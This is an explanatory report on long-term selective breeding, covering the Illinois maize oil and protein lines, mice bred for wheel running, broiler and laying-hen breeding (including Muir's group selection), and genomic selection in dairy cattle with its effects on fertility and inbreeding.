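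The high-oil line does not fit this estimate well. Dudley gives an inbreeding coefficient above 0.8 for every line at generation 70, which implies at most about 22 effective parents. With an initial gain of 0.22 points, the theory predicts a total gain of about 9.7 points of oil, half of it by generation 31. By generation 80, the line should have been gaining about 0.035 points a generation. It actually gained at least 15 points in a century and was still gaining 0.16 points a generation near the end. Rare variants could raise the predicted total to about 19 points, but they would not explain why the line slowed so little.

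Robertson thought his theory would be more useful for designing and interpreting experiments than for predicting exact results. The theory leaves out new mutations, and he listed linkage (the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together) among its defects.

### Why the high lines kept responding

Part of the explanation is that many genes affect oil content. In 2004 Laurie and colleagues published a study of a cross between the high- and low-oil lines of generation 70. They used descendants that had interbred for ten generations, which breaks up blocks of neighbouring genes, and looked for links between 479 DNA markers and oil content in 500 families. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the lines, and that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it.

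Dudley estimates that only about a fifth of the copies of the genes affecting oil in Burr's White were favourable variants. If there were 50 of these genes, an average founding plant would have had 20 favourable copies out of a possible 100. A plant with all 100 would almost never occur by chance, but selection could move the line towards one over many generations. The lines could therefore go beyond anything in the founding stock without any new variants.

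Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, helps selection because favourable variants often start on different copies of the same chromosome, and only an exchange can put them on one copy. When researchers crossed the high and low lines and let the offspring interbreed, genetic variance fell. Dudley takes this as evidence that each line had built up blocks of variants that pushed the trait in the same direction.

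Interactions between genes and new mutations could also have supplied fresh variation. A gene that makes no difference in one genetic background may matter in another, so selection can create useful variance as it changes the background. Dudley sees signs of this in crosses between high- and low-oil lines, whose offspring had less oil than the average of their parents. The geneticist Bruce Walsh argued that the Illinois results could not be explained without mutation, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes flour beetles whose pupal weight responded to selection for 130 generations, most plausibly because of new mutations. Dudley accepts that mutation probably contributed in maize but doubts that anyone can separate its effects from those of gene interactions.

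Some renewal of variance seems likely. With 22 effective parents, the high-oil line should have lost nearly half its genetic variance between generations 69 and 98, but Dudley and Lambert found no significant change, though their test may have been too weak to detect a moderate loss.

The steady gains at Illinois were also much slower than maize could achieve. Chinese breeders started from a mixture of 12 inbred lines and raised oil content from 4.71 to 15.55 per cent in 18 cycles of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. The Illinois high-oil line took about 50 generations to reach the same level.

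### Mice that reached a plateau

In many selection experiments, the trait eventually stops changing. In 1993 researchers bought 224 mice and, after two generations of random mating, divided their descendants into eight closed lines of ten pairs each, four selected for running and four kept as unselected controls. They gave each young mouse in the selected lines a running wheel for six days and bred from the male and female in each family that ran furthest on the last two days. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) reports that the selected lines reached a plateau between generations 17 and 25, at about three times the running of the controls. Selection has since continued past the hundredth generation.

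Population size does not explain why the mice stopped and the high-oil maize did not. Each mouse line had about 35 effective parents, more than the maize lines, so by Robertson's theory the halfway point could have come as late as generation 49. He suggested that a line that reaches it much earlier has probably fixed most of its useful variants. But Hiramatsu and colleagues cite analyses that found that neither a loss of heritable variance nor opposing natural selection explained the plateau. Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024), in *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, found considerable genetic diversity at generation 61. The genomic regions that most clearly separated runners from controls were also almost entirely different from those at generation 22, so the genes apparently kept changing while the distance run stayed the same.

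A physical limit on running could plausibly explain the plateau, though nobody has established one. The four selected lines levelled off at about the same daily distance, some by running faster and others by running for longer. If each had stopped improving because it lost useful genetic variants by chance, their plateaus would probably have differed more. The low-oil maize is similar, since it still had genetic variation when its oil content had no room left to fall. The high-oil line, by contrast, still had starch that oil could replace.

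Loss of variants does seem to explain another plateau, in mice selected for nest-building. Hiramatsu and colleagues describe how those lines stopped responding to selection at around generation 20. Researchers later crossed replicate lines, which could restore variants that one line had lost and the other had kept. The crosses passed the old limits after eight to ten more generations of selection.

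### What the extreme lines lost

By 1908 the high-protein line had lost yield, even though the breeders were taking seed ears from the most productive rows. Smith judged that selection for protein was the cause. The other three lines had mostly kept their yields.

Both high lines also lost starch, the main component of an ordinary kernel. In Dudley's side-by-side trials, starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 per cent in the high-oil line between generations 65 and 100, and from 32.7 to 23.4 per cent in the high-protein line over almost the same period. A breeder could have expected this from the strong negative correlation between starch and protein. It was harder to foresee that protein would rise in both the high-oil and the low-oil line over the first 70 generations, because a genetic correlation between oil and protein should have moved protein in opposite directions in the two lines.

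The extra protein was also less useful than the percentages suggest. The breeders wanted a better feed, but they selected for nitrogen, because Smith's chemists calculated protein by multiplying a sample's nitrogen by 6.25. This method does not distinguish one protein from another. *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds* reports that most of the increase in the high-protein line consisted of prolamins, storage proteins with very little lysine. Animals must get lysine, an amino acid, from food, and ordinary maize is already short of it.

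## Chickens bred for meat and for eggs

Most selective breeding is commercial, unlike the Illinois maize experiment, and chicken breeding is one of the best-documented examples. Breeders have divided the species into broilers for meat and layers for eggs. Modern broiler breeding began with a "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition launched in 1945, and breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, broilers needed 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now need five or six, though feed also improved over those decades.

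### Old and modern meat birds side by side

Researchers can separate the effects of feed and breeding because a few institutions have kept unselected flocks of old broilers. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) describes an experiment with one of these flocks, which stood for the broilers of 1957, and a commercial strain of 2001 called the Ross 308. The researchers fed some birds of each strain a typical 1957 diet and others a typical 2001 diet. The results at 42 days were:

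| Bird | Feed | Weight | Feed per gram of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1957 | 539 g | 2.34 g |
| 1957 | 2001 | 578 g | 2.14 g |
| 2001 | 1957 | 2,126 g | 1.92 g |
| 2001 | 2001 | 2,672 g | 1.62 g |

The modern bird on the 2001 diet weighed 2,133 g more than the old bird on the 1957 diet. Changing only the bird added 1,587 g on the 1957 diet, or 74 per cent of that difference, and 2,094 g on the 2001 diet, or 98 per cent. The average is 86 per cent, in line with the usual estimate that genes account for 85 to 90 per cent of the gain. There is no single correct share, because better feed added 546 g to the modern bird and only 39 g to the old one. Selection had produced a bird that could make use of a richer diet, much as the high-protein maize responded faster once it had more nitrogen.

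In a later experiment at the University of Alberta, researchers raised three strains on the same modern diet: one unselected since 1957, one unselected since 1978, and the Ross 308 of 2005. At 42 days the birds weighed 586 g, 1,205 g and about 2,780 g. Weight therefore rose by about 3.5 per cent a year up to 1978 and by about 3.1 per cent a year after that, while the yearly gain doubled from 29 g to 58 g. Both old strains weighed less than researchers had recorded when the strains were new, so they may have become slightly lighter over the decades. With the original weights, the later rate falls to just under 3 per cent. Over half a century, weight grew at a close to steady percentage rate, though three strains are too few to rule out short jumps between the dates.

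For a given carcass weight, the main breast muscle was no larger in the 1978 birds than in those of 1957. By 2005 its share of the bird's weight was 79 per cent higher in males and 85 per cent higher in females than in 1957. In the meantime, the share of broilers that American producers sold whole had fallen from 83 per cent in 1962 to 11 per cent in 2005, when most customers were buying parts or processed meat. The breast began to outgrow the rest of the body only after breast meat became a larger part of the selection target, by which time selection had already doubled the bird's weight.

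The growth rate of broilers may now be close to a limit. Fast-growing broilers reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in 34 or 35 days. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird growing at the apparent biological maximum would reach that weight only 1.2 days sooner and save 8 per cent of the feed energy.

### What came with fast growth

Farmers slaughter a broiler within weeks, but its parents have to stay healthy and fertile for much longer. The parent flocks that supplied the Alberta chicks were 46 weeks old. Breeders wanted birds that were heavy at six weeks, and the adults became much heavier too. Growth curves fitted to the three strains give mature weights of 2.4 kg for the 1957 birds, 3.6 kg for the 1978 birds and 7.1 kg for the 2005 birds. Parents that eat as much as they like become too heavy to breed well, so farmers ration their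 feed. This is a welfare problem, because the parents have the same large appetite that makes broilers profitable and are left hungry.

Skeletal defects also increased. The 2005 birds had much more breast muscle at the front of the body, but for a given carcass weight their drumsticks were smaller than those of either older strain. They also stood with their legs further apart and their heads drawn back, probably to keep their balance. Leg trouble was a recognised side effect of rapid growth by the 1990s, and *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers* (Havenstein, 1994) measured tibial dyschondroplasia, a disorder of the shin bone, alongside weight and deaths.

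More muscle also needs more oxygen, so the heart has to pump more blood through the lungs. In susceptible birds, the lungs' blood vessels cannot carry the extra flow, so pressure rises and overloads the right side of the heart. Fluid may then collect in the abdomen (ascites). *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes this to muscles that outgrew the heart and lungs, and cites a comparison of two strains in which the faster-growing one had more deaths from ascites. The Alberta dissections complicate that explanation a little, because heart weight at a given carcass weight did not differ significantly between the 1957 and 2005 birds. The heart had kept up with the body as a whole, but the breast muscle had grown faster than the body.

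*The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* points out that fast growth does not inevitably lead to heart failure. In the 2003 experiment, about twice as many modern birds as old ones died, but deaths were low in both strains. A general explanation for such problems is that an animal has limited resources. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe how growth or egg production can leave too little for immune defence and coping with stress. If so, selection for output will tend to weaken the bird in several ways at once, including some that nobody has thought to measure.

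### Adding health to the selection index

The usual remedy is to select on an index, a single score that adds up an animal's estimated breeding values for several traits, each with its own weight. Suppose growth and leg soundness have a genetic correlation of −0.3, and a breeder knows every bird's breeding value for both. With each trait measured in genetic standard deviations, the index is:

I = growth + w × soundness

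The responses per unit of selection intensity are:

growth: (1 − 0.3w) / √(1 + w² − 0.6w)

soundness: (w − 0.3) / √(1 + w² − 0.6w)

If w, the weight on leg soundness, is 0, the breeder selects on growth alone, which rises by 1 while soundness falls by 0.3. If w is 0.3, soundness stays the same and growth still rises by 0.95, only 5 per cent less than when w is 0. If w is 1, both traits improve by 0.59. The amount of growth lost by holding soundness steady depends heavily on the correlation between the two traits. If the correlation were −0.7, the loss would be 29 per cent.

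The calculation assumes that the breeder has accurate breeding values for both traits, which are hardest to obtain for health traits. Early broiler breeders concentrated on weight, feed use and meat yield, which were easy to measure and highly heritable. Their indexes became more balanced as statistical methods improved. But leg condition, bone strength and disease resistance are often expensive to record or only weakly heritable, and in 2014 Muir and colleagues still described welfare traits in poultry as poorly defined and rarely measured. They suggested that broiler breeders might have to put less emphasis on growth. That could be expensive, since in the study of energy limits, a slower-growing bird that took 56 days to reach slaughter weight needed 27 per cent more feed energy.

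Layer breeders have gone further. According to *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens*, breeding goals for most commercial lines include survival and behaviour as well as egg number, egg quality and body weight. Breeders also test families of hens on different farms and in different kinds of housing. A breeder interviewed in WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* called survival the most responsive trait, ahead of egg production and temperament. This is a company's account of its own work, with no control line to check it against.

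*Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* shows smaller genetic gains in laying for hens in group cages than for hens in single cages. A breeder who recorded only hens living alone would overestimate the gains on farms with shared cages.

Choosing the right behaviour to record is also difficult. Muir and colleagues describe a flighty strain that panicked when disturbed, but whose heart rate returned to normal sooner than that of a more docile strain. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move, so selecting for stillness to get calmer hens might have produced more fearful ones. In another case, breeders produced lines with high and low levels of a stress hormone during social conflict, but the lines responded similarly to a stress that did not involve other birds.

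### Selecting whole cages of hens

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment to breed out this behavior. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together, nine to a cage with untrimmed beaks, then kept or rejected the whole family based on its results as a group (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). The table gives yearly results for the selected line.

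| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from better survival, which roughly doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Laying continued to improve by about 4 per cent a generation.

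The unselected control hens lived in single-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent of them died in generation 6. Selection had therefore made a shared cage about as safe as a single one. But because the control hens lived alone, the comparison cannot show whether conditions in the shared cages also improved over the years.

A later test dealt with that problem by putting three stocks in the same housing: the group-selected hens, the control, and a commercial strain from the same original stock, which its owner had continued to select for output in single-bird cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) describes the test, which kept each stock in both single cages and cages of 12. In single cages the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the control hens the fewest. In the 12-hen cages the group-selected hens laid the most, and by 58 weeks of age 20 per cent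 of them had died, compared with 54 per cent of the control hens and 89 per cent of the commercial hens.

Those death rates are higher than a farmer would expect, because the researchers left the beaks intact and the lights bright so as not to limit the pecking. The benefit may also be hard to use, because most commercial hens are crosses between lines. When breeders crossed the gentle hens with a commercial line, the offspring were about as aggressive and as likely to die as the commercial birds.

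In 1996, Muir compared group-selected hens with an unselected control. The individually selected birds in the later test came from a company that had tested each hen alone. Popular accounts often describe a different experiment. Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*, for example, describes Muir breeding one line from the best hen in each cage and another from the best cages.

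A quail experiment comes closer to the popular version. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* describes selecting birds for weight at 43 days. Some cages held half-siblings and others held random cage-mates, but the statistical method was the same for both. With random cage-mates, the method amounts to selecting individuals. Weight rose ten times as fast in the family cages, and the gain in the random cages was too small to distinguish from zero. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the random cages.

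### Why the best layer can be a bad parent

A hen in a shared cage affects her own egg count and the counts of the hens around her. A hen that drives others from the feeder may lay well because she eats their share. Her record includes what she gained and leaves out what they lost. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, therefore give each animal two breeding values, a direct one for the effect of its genes on its own result and a social one for their effect on each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, the total is:

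total breeding value = direct + (n − 1) × social

Suppose a hen's genes add 20 eggs to her own total but reduce the total of each of her eight cage-mates by 4. Her total breeding value is 20 − (8 × 4), or −12 eggs. A breeder comparing individual records would choose her as a parent, but a flock of her daughters would lay fewer eggs than the flock she came from.

If cage-mates are unrelated, the response to selecting the best individuals is:

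R = i × [V + (n − 1) × C] / σP

Here V is the genetic variance of the direct effects, C is the covariance between direct and social effects, and i and σP are the selection intensity and the trait's standard deviation, as before. Suppose a cage holds nine hens, with V at 100, C at −15 and σP at 30 eggs. If the breeder keeps the best fifth (i = 1.40), the ordinary breeder's equation, which leaves out C, gives a gain of 4.7 eggs a generation. The full formula gives a loss of 0.9. The ordinary equation is wrong here because each hen's small effects on her eight cagemates together outweigh the large effect on herself.

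Selecting whole cages avoids favoring aggressive hens because a cage's total reflects both the extra eggs an aggressive hen lays and the drop in her cage-mates' laying. It works best when the hens in a cage are sisters. Sisters share many genes, so a family that tends to peck mostly harms its own members and lowers its own score. The breeder doesn't need to see which hen pecked which. However, rejecting whole families increases inbreeding.

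Individual selection does not always backfire. Ellen and colleagues used measured genetic values to predict how it would affect the survival time of hens housed with unrelated cage-mates. In purebred hens they predicted a gain of 9.7 days per unit of selection intensity, because birds that lived longer did not tend to harm their cage-mates. In crossbred hens they predicted a loss of 8.1 days, because birds that lived longer did tend to harm their cage-mates. They predicted that selecting cages of full sisters would add 22 days in the purebreds and 24 in the crossbreds.

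The method has proved harder to apply in a company's normal breeding programme. Over six generations, breeders kept candidates in single cages and chose them by the survival of their relatives in family cages. Survival data arrived late in the hens' lives, so the breeders had to mate most candidates before they had much of it, and selection was weak. Hens bred for high survival outlived the control hens by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. The gap in survival between the lines bred for high and low survival was 26 to 29 days in all three comparisons, on average about what theory predicted. The high-survival hens were also less fearful, although the breeders had not selected for that.

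### Side effects and wrong measurements

Weak legs in broilers and violence among caged commercial hens are both unwanted results of selection, but they arose differently. Broiler breeders selected for the heavy, meaty birds they wanted and got them. The leg and heart problems were correlated responses, or side effects, of that selection. Egg breeders who selected hens in single cages measured the wrong thing, because farmers wanted eggs from a full cage and a hen's output alone is a poor guide to that. The nitrogen test for protein in maize had a similar fault, since it counted nitrogen that was of little use to the animals eating the grain.

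The two problems also need different remedies. A broiler breeder can keep selecting for weight and add leg soundness to the selection index, though this sacrifices some growth. A layer breeder can't learn about pecking from the egg counts of hens caged alone, however much weight those counts get. The breeder has to record hens housed in groups, as Muir did, and selecting on those records may improve both output and welfare.

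Whether a breeding target was correct also depends on what people wanted. A company that wants cheap meat can regard six-week weight as the right measure and lameness as a side effect. For someone who wanted a healthy chicken that also grows quickly, six-week weight was an incomplete measure from the start. To tell an incomplete measure from a side effect, breeders must say what they want before looking at the scores, then check the offspring in the conditions where people will use them. For example, the commercial hens were still the best layers of the three stocks when kept in single cages.

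## Dairy cattle before and after genomic selection

Dairy breeders cannot measure a bull's milk yield the way poultry breeders can weigh a cockerel or count a hen's eggs. They have to choose bulls carefully, because artificial insemination lets one bull father thousands of daughters. For most of the twentieth century they judged a bull by his daughters' milk, which was accurate but slow. From 2009, American breeders could judge a bull by his DNA soon after birth. The cattle record therefore shows what happened when a large breeding programme changed its method while the breed and the main traits stayed the same.

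### Judging a bull by his daughters

In a progeny test, farmers use a young bull's semen in many herds, and the breeding company waits to see how much milk his daughters give. Hutchins and Funes-Leal (2025) report in *After a Decade of Genomic Testing, Are Milk Yields Being Impacted?* that a bull is usually about five before the company advertises him for sale. He matures at about one year old, and his daughters need at least three more years to be born, grow up and start giving milk.

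American evaluators at first judged bulls by averaging their daughters' yields or comparing the daughters with their mothers (Guinan, 2021, *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*). In 1989 they adopted a version of the pedigree method BLUP that evaluates bulls and cows together.

A single daughter reveals little about her father, because her yield also depends on her mother, her feed and luck. An average over many daughters in different herds removes most of these influences. If a bull has n daughters by different mothers, with one record each and no shared environment, the accuracy of his test is:

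r = √(n / (n + k)), where k = (4 − h²) / h²

For a trait with a heritability of 0.3, k is about 12, and 50 daughters give an accuracy of 0.90. Guinan gives a heritability of only 0.04 for cow fertility. k is then 99, so 50 daughters give an accuracy of 0.58, and a breeder would need more than 400 to reach 0.90.

### How genomic selection works

Genomic selection predicts an animal's breeding value from thousands of DNA markers, places in the genome where animals of the same breed differ by a single letter. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard described the method in 2001, several years before anyone could read enough markers cheaply. The first commercial chip for cattle, which read about 54,000 markers, came out in December 2007.

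1. Breeders assemble a reference population of animals with both DNA readings and good records. At first these were mostly bulls that already had many daughters. Breeding companies had kept frozen semen from them, which supplied the DNA.
2. A statistical model estimates the effect of each marker on the trait. An animal carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant at each marker, so the model for its evaluation, y, is y = μ + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + e. Each x is a number of copies, and each β is the effect of one copy.
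3. The breeder takes a DNA sample from a newborn calf, multiplies its copies at each marker by the estimated effects and adds up the results.

The second step is difficult because there may be far more markers than animals in the reference population, so many different sets of effects would fit the records perfectly. One solution is to choose the effects that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared β)

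where a larger λ keeps the estimated effects closer to zero. Other versions assume that many markers have no effect at all and that a few have fairly large ones, as Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues (2009) do in *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction of genome-wide estimates*.

Suppose there are only three markers, with estimated effects of +40, −25 and +10 lb of milk per copy. A calf with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores 80 − 25, or 55 lb. His full brother, with 1, 1 and 2 copies, scores 35 lb. Their pedigrees are identical, so before genomic selection a breeder could not have known which brother was better until their daughters gave milk.

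A marker is useful if it lies close enough to a gene that affects milk for cattle to inherit the two together, so it does not have to be the gene itself. That association can weaken over the generations, and predictions are less accurate for animals only distantly related to the reference population. Breeders therefore still need milk records from large numbers of cows.

Predictions are usually judged by their reliability, which is the square of their accuracy. Hutchins and Funes-Leal give average reliabilities of 28 to 38 per cent for a bull judged only by his parents, 65 to 75 per cent with a DNA test, and 90 to 95 per cent once he has daughters in milk. The corresponding accuracies are about 0.53 to 0.62, 0.81 to 0.87 and 0.95 to 0.97. The British Cattle Breeders Club's *Genomics and where it can take us* reports an early check on 642 Holstein bulls that had DNA-based evaluations in 2012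 and at least 50 daughters each by the end of 2014. Bulls that ranked high on the DNA test generally kept their rank.

### Why a less accurate test gives faster gains

The yearly-gain formula from the section on forecasting explains why breeders accepted a less accurate test. The values here are illustrations rather than measurements. In both cases the breeder keeps the best twentieth of candidates, so i is 2.06:

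progeny testing: 2.06 × 0.90 × σA / 6.5 = 0.29 σA a year

genomic selection: 2.06 × 0.75 × σA / 2.5 = 0.62 σA a year

A DNA test is a sixth less accurate than progeny testing, but it lets the breeder fit 2.6 generations into the time one used to take, so the yearly gain roughly doubles. With 2.5 years between generations, a DNA test with an accuracy of only 0.35 would have matched the yearly gain from progeny testing.

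The formula overstates how well breeders could have done much earlier by choosing young bulls on their parents' records, which had an accuracy above 0.5. It assumes that breeders could still be just as selective. But parents' records give full brothers the same score, and the sons of a few elite parents would also have scored much alike, so breeders would have had little to choose between.

The formula also treats all parents alike, whereas dairy breeders choose the parents of future bulls more strictly than those of ordinary cows. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, therefore used a model with four paths: fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows. The yearly gain is the sum of the four groups' genetic superiority divided by the sum of their generation intervals. Guinan gives these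 intervals for US Holsteins:

| Path | Before genomic selection | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 7.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Fathers of cows | 6.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Mothers of cows | 3.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Sum | 21.8 years | 11.4 years |

If the chosen parents had been as superior as before, the shorter generation intervals alone would have raised the yearly gain by 91 per cent. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that this superiority had changed little for yield traits, and that yearly gains in those traits had risen by 50 to 100 per cent. The model may overstate the results for ordinary farms, since it assumes a closed population and better describes the elite herds that produce bulls.

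Schaeffer forecast this change in 2006 with a simulation suggesting that genomic selection could double the rate of gain (cited in Cole, 2025, *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*). Like the breeder's equation, his forecast did not require knowing which genes affect the trait.

### What happened in US Holsteins

The first official genomic evaluations for Holsteins came out in January 2009. By 2012 farmers were using young, DNA-tested bulls for more than half of all artificial inseminations, and by 2020 for 73 per cent.

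Every five years, American evaluators reset the baseline for their genetic scores and publish how much the average cow's score has changed. The next table compares an interval before genomic selection, reported by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), with a recent one. The recent figures come from *Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025) by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which now runs the national evaluations. All figures are average yearly changes in what a cow is expected to pass on to a daughter, which is half her breeding value.

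| Trait in Holsteins | Yearly gain, cows born 2000 to 2005 | Yearly gain, cows born 2015 to 2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 83 lb | 150 lb | 1.8 |
| Fat | 3.0 lb | 8.8 lb | 2.9 |
| Protein | 2.8 lb | 5.8 lb | 2.1 |
| Productive life | 0.12 months | 0.46 months | 3.9 |

Other estimates vary with the animals and years compared. *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, the published version of Guinan's study, reports that the rate of gain has increased by up to 192 per cent since 2009. Cole finds that the rate among Holstein bulls almost doubled for protein but rose by only about 50 per cent for fat. CDCB reports that Holstein sires' average gain in net merit, an index of lifetime profit, rose from $40.33 a year in 2005–2010 to $79.20 in 2016–2020.

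Evaluators also revised the selection index several times in these years, and most American farmers are paid for fat and protein rather than for the weight of milk. The large increase for fat may therefore reflect a change in breeding goals as well as genomic selection.

French results were more modest. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues report in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (2019) that the generation interval for Holstein bulls halved but yearly gain rose by only 33 per cent, so gain per generation must have fallen by about a third. In the Normande breed, the interval shrank by a similar factor of 1.9 and yearly gain rose by 71 per cent.

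### Whether milk yield ever jumped

*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma et al., 2019) describes an almost straight-line rise in annual milk yield before genomic selection, from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004, an average gain of about 125 kg each year. The University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964 under the same management as a selected line. Yield did not change in the unselected line but followed the national trend in the selected line.

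The genetic trend became steeper after 2009, which is different from a jump in its level. Even a sudden switch to genomic selection could have produced only a small jump. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that all breeders changed in a single year from parents aged 6.5 to parents aged 2.5. The younger parents would benefit from four more years of progress, worth about 1.1 σA, but the less accurate test would reduce this gain by about 0.3 σA. The first calves would then be about 0.8 σA above the old trend, or about three years of progress at the earlier rate. That is well short of ten years of progress, an amount that AI Impacts finds a single technological advance seldom exceeds.

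Farmers kept using older bulls alongside the young ones, which spread the change over several years. Comparisons between cows born five years apart could miss a small jump, but the yearly figures for actual milk production do not show one either. According to Hutchins and Funes-Leal, the average yield of American cows grew by about 1.3 per cent a year both before and after 2010.

The predicted milk-producing ability of bulls on the market grew by 2.53 per cent a year before genomic testing and by 4.26 per cent a year afterwards. Hutchins and Funes-Leal expected growth in national milk yields to speed up too, but it did not. They suggest that some of the new bulls' daughters do well only under certain kinds of management. Growth in yields did pick up after 2013 in states with smaller herds. The evaluations of bulls also rely on farms in recording schemes, which covered about 44 per cent of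 American cows in 2022 and may not be typical. Hutchins and Funes-Leal doubt that heat is to blame, because it would have had to worsen sharply just as genomic testing arrived.

The missing acceleration is smaller than it appears from the bull figures. When the milk figures in the table are doubled to get breeding values, the average cow's genetic merit rose by about 167 lb a year in the earlier period and 301 lb in the later one. The extra 134 lb is about half a per cent of a typical Holstein's yearly yield of 26,000 lb. Half a per cent a year should still have been visible after a decade, unless improvements in feeding and management slowed at the same time. Cole's figures fit that explanation. He attributes 60 per cent of the rise in Holstein protein yield since 1970 to genetics, but 67 per cent of the rise since 2009.

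Extending the 1964–2004 trend in a straight line would have given a poor forecast of the later genetic gains. Schaeffer's forecast was much better because he knew a new method was coming and could calculate its effect on the generation interval.

### The fall and partial recovery of fertility

As milk yield rose, cows became harder to get pregnant. Holsteins in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than Holsteins in 1964. Fertility did not fall in Minnesota's unselected line, so management cannot have been the main cause. Nobody was selecting for infertile cows, and Ma and colleagues conclude that fertility declined as a correlated response to selection for milk.

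Evaluators measure fertility by daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each three-week cycle. Guinan reports that the average breeding value for this trait was 13.55 percentage points lower in Holstein bulls born in 2008 than in those born in 1975.

Fertility declined genetically despite its low heritability. When breeders select for one trait, the correlated response in a second trait depends on how much the animals vary genetically in that second trait, not on how much feed, weather and luck also affect it. These influences made the genetic decline in fertility hard to see and hard to select against, but they did not slow it.

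Breeders also had little incentive to look for the decline in fertility. Milk made up 52 per cent of the selection index in 1971, and the United States had no national genetic evaluation for daughter pregnancy rate until 2003. Evaluators increased the trait's weight in the net merit index in 2006. The long decline in Holstein bulls' breeding values for the trait ended with bulls born around 2008, and the values have since risen slightly. Holstein cows' breeding values have stayed roughly level since 2010. Breeders have therefore stopped the decline but have not restored fertility to its 1975 level.

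García-Ruiz and colleagues report more positive results, finding that under genomic selection the genetic trend for fertility went from near zero to strongly favourable, and yearly gains in fertility, productive life and udder health increased three- to fourfold. Such traits could benefit most from genomic selection because, under progeny testing, even 50 daughters gave an unreliable evaluation of a bull's fertility. A genomic evaluation also uses data from the daughters of thousands of other bulls that share his markers.

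The decline in Holstein fertility stopped just as genomic evaluations were beginning, which suggests that changing the index did more to end it than changing the method. Evidence from Jersey cattle supports this. Jersey breeders got genomic evaluations on the same day as Holstein breeders and also made faster gains in milk, but Guinan found that Jersey fertility kept falling. The breeds have different indexes and histories, so this is not a clean test. Still, a better method speeds up progress towards whatever the index rewards, and it can also speed up the side effects.

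Some side effects may have gone unrecorded. In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco list informal industry reports of short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle. They add that better management can make up for the losses. If so, a farmer may not notice that the animals have become less hardy until conditions get worse.

### Inbreeding and the room left for improvement

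Faster turnover has also made Holsteins more inbred. A calf's inbreeding coefficient is the probability that its two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. A DNA-based estimate for North American Holsteins rose from 12 per cent in 2011 to 15 per cent in 2016, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. Other estimates are lower because they use different definitions of inbreeding, but they have also risen. Guinan gives 12.7 per cent for Holstein bulls born in 2017, and Ag Proud's *The impact of genomics on rapid increase of inbreeding of Holsteins* gives 13.7 per cent for young bulls born in 2019.

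Evaluators also calculate expected future inbreeding, which is how inbred an animal's offspring would be if it mated at random within the breed. The Bullvine, a trade publication, reports that the Holstein average rose from 7.5 to 9.4 per cent when evaluators moved the baseline in April 2025 from cows born in 2015 to cows born in 2020. As a rough estimate, assuming a generation takes about three years, inbreeding would rise this quickly in an idealised herd with about 40 effective parents, which is very few for a breed with millions of cows.

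Hutchins and Funes-Leal count three times as many bulls on the market as before 2009, but unrelated bulls are scarce. In Dairy Herd Management's article *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching Moderate to High Levels*, Penn State geneticist Chad Dechow says breeders insist on using only the best bulls. The best bulls mostly come from the same families. In France, genomic selection sped up the loss of genetic diversity in Holsteins but not in the Montbéliarde or Normande breeds, so a faster loss is not inevitable.

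Inbred cows tend to be less fertile and to give less milk. The Bullvine puts the loss at 177 to 400 lb of milk over a cow's lifetime for each percentage point of inbreeding. On that estimate, the rise of 1.9 points would reduce lifetime milk by roughly 340 to 760 lb. Over the same five birth years, genetic merit for milk rose by about 1,500 lb per lactation, or 4,500 lb over the three lactations of an average cow. Inbreeding would have cancelled between 7 and 17 per cent of that gain. This calculation leaves out harmful recessive genes, which inbreeding makes more likely to cause disease, and the loss of variation that breeders may need later.

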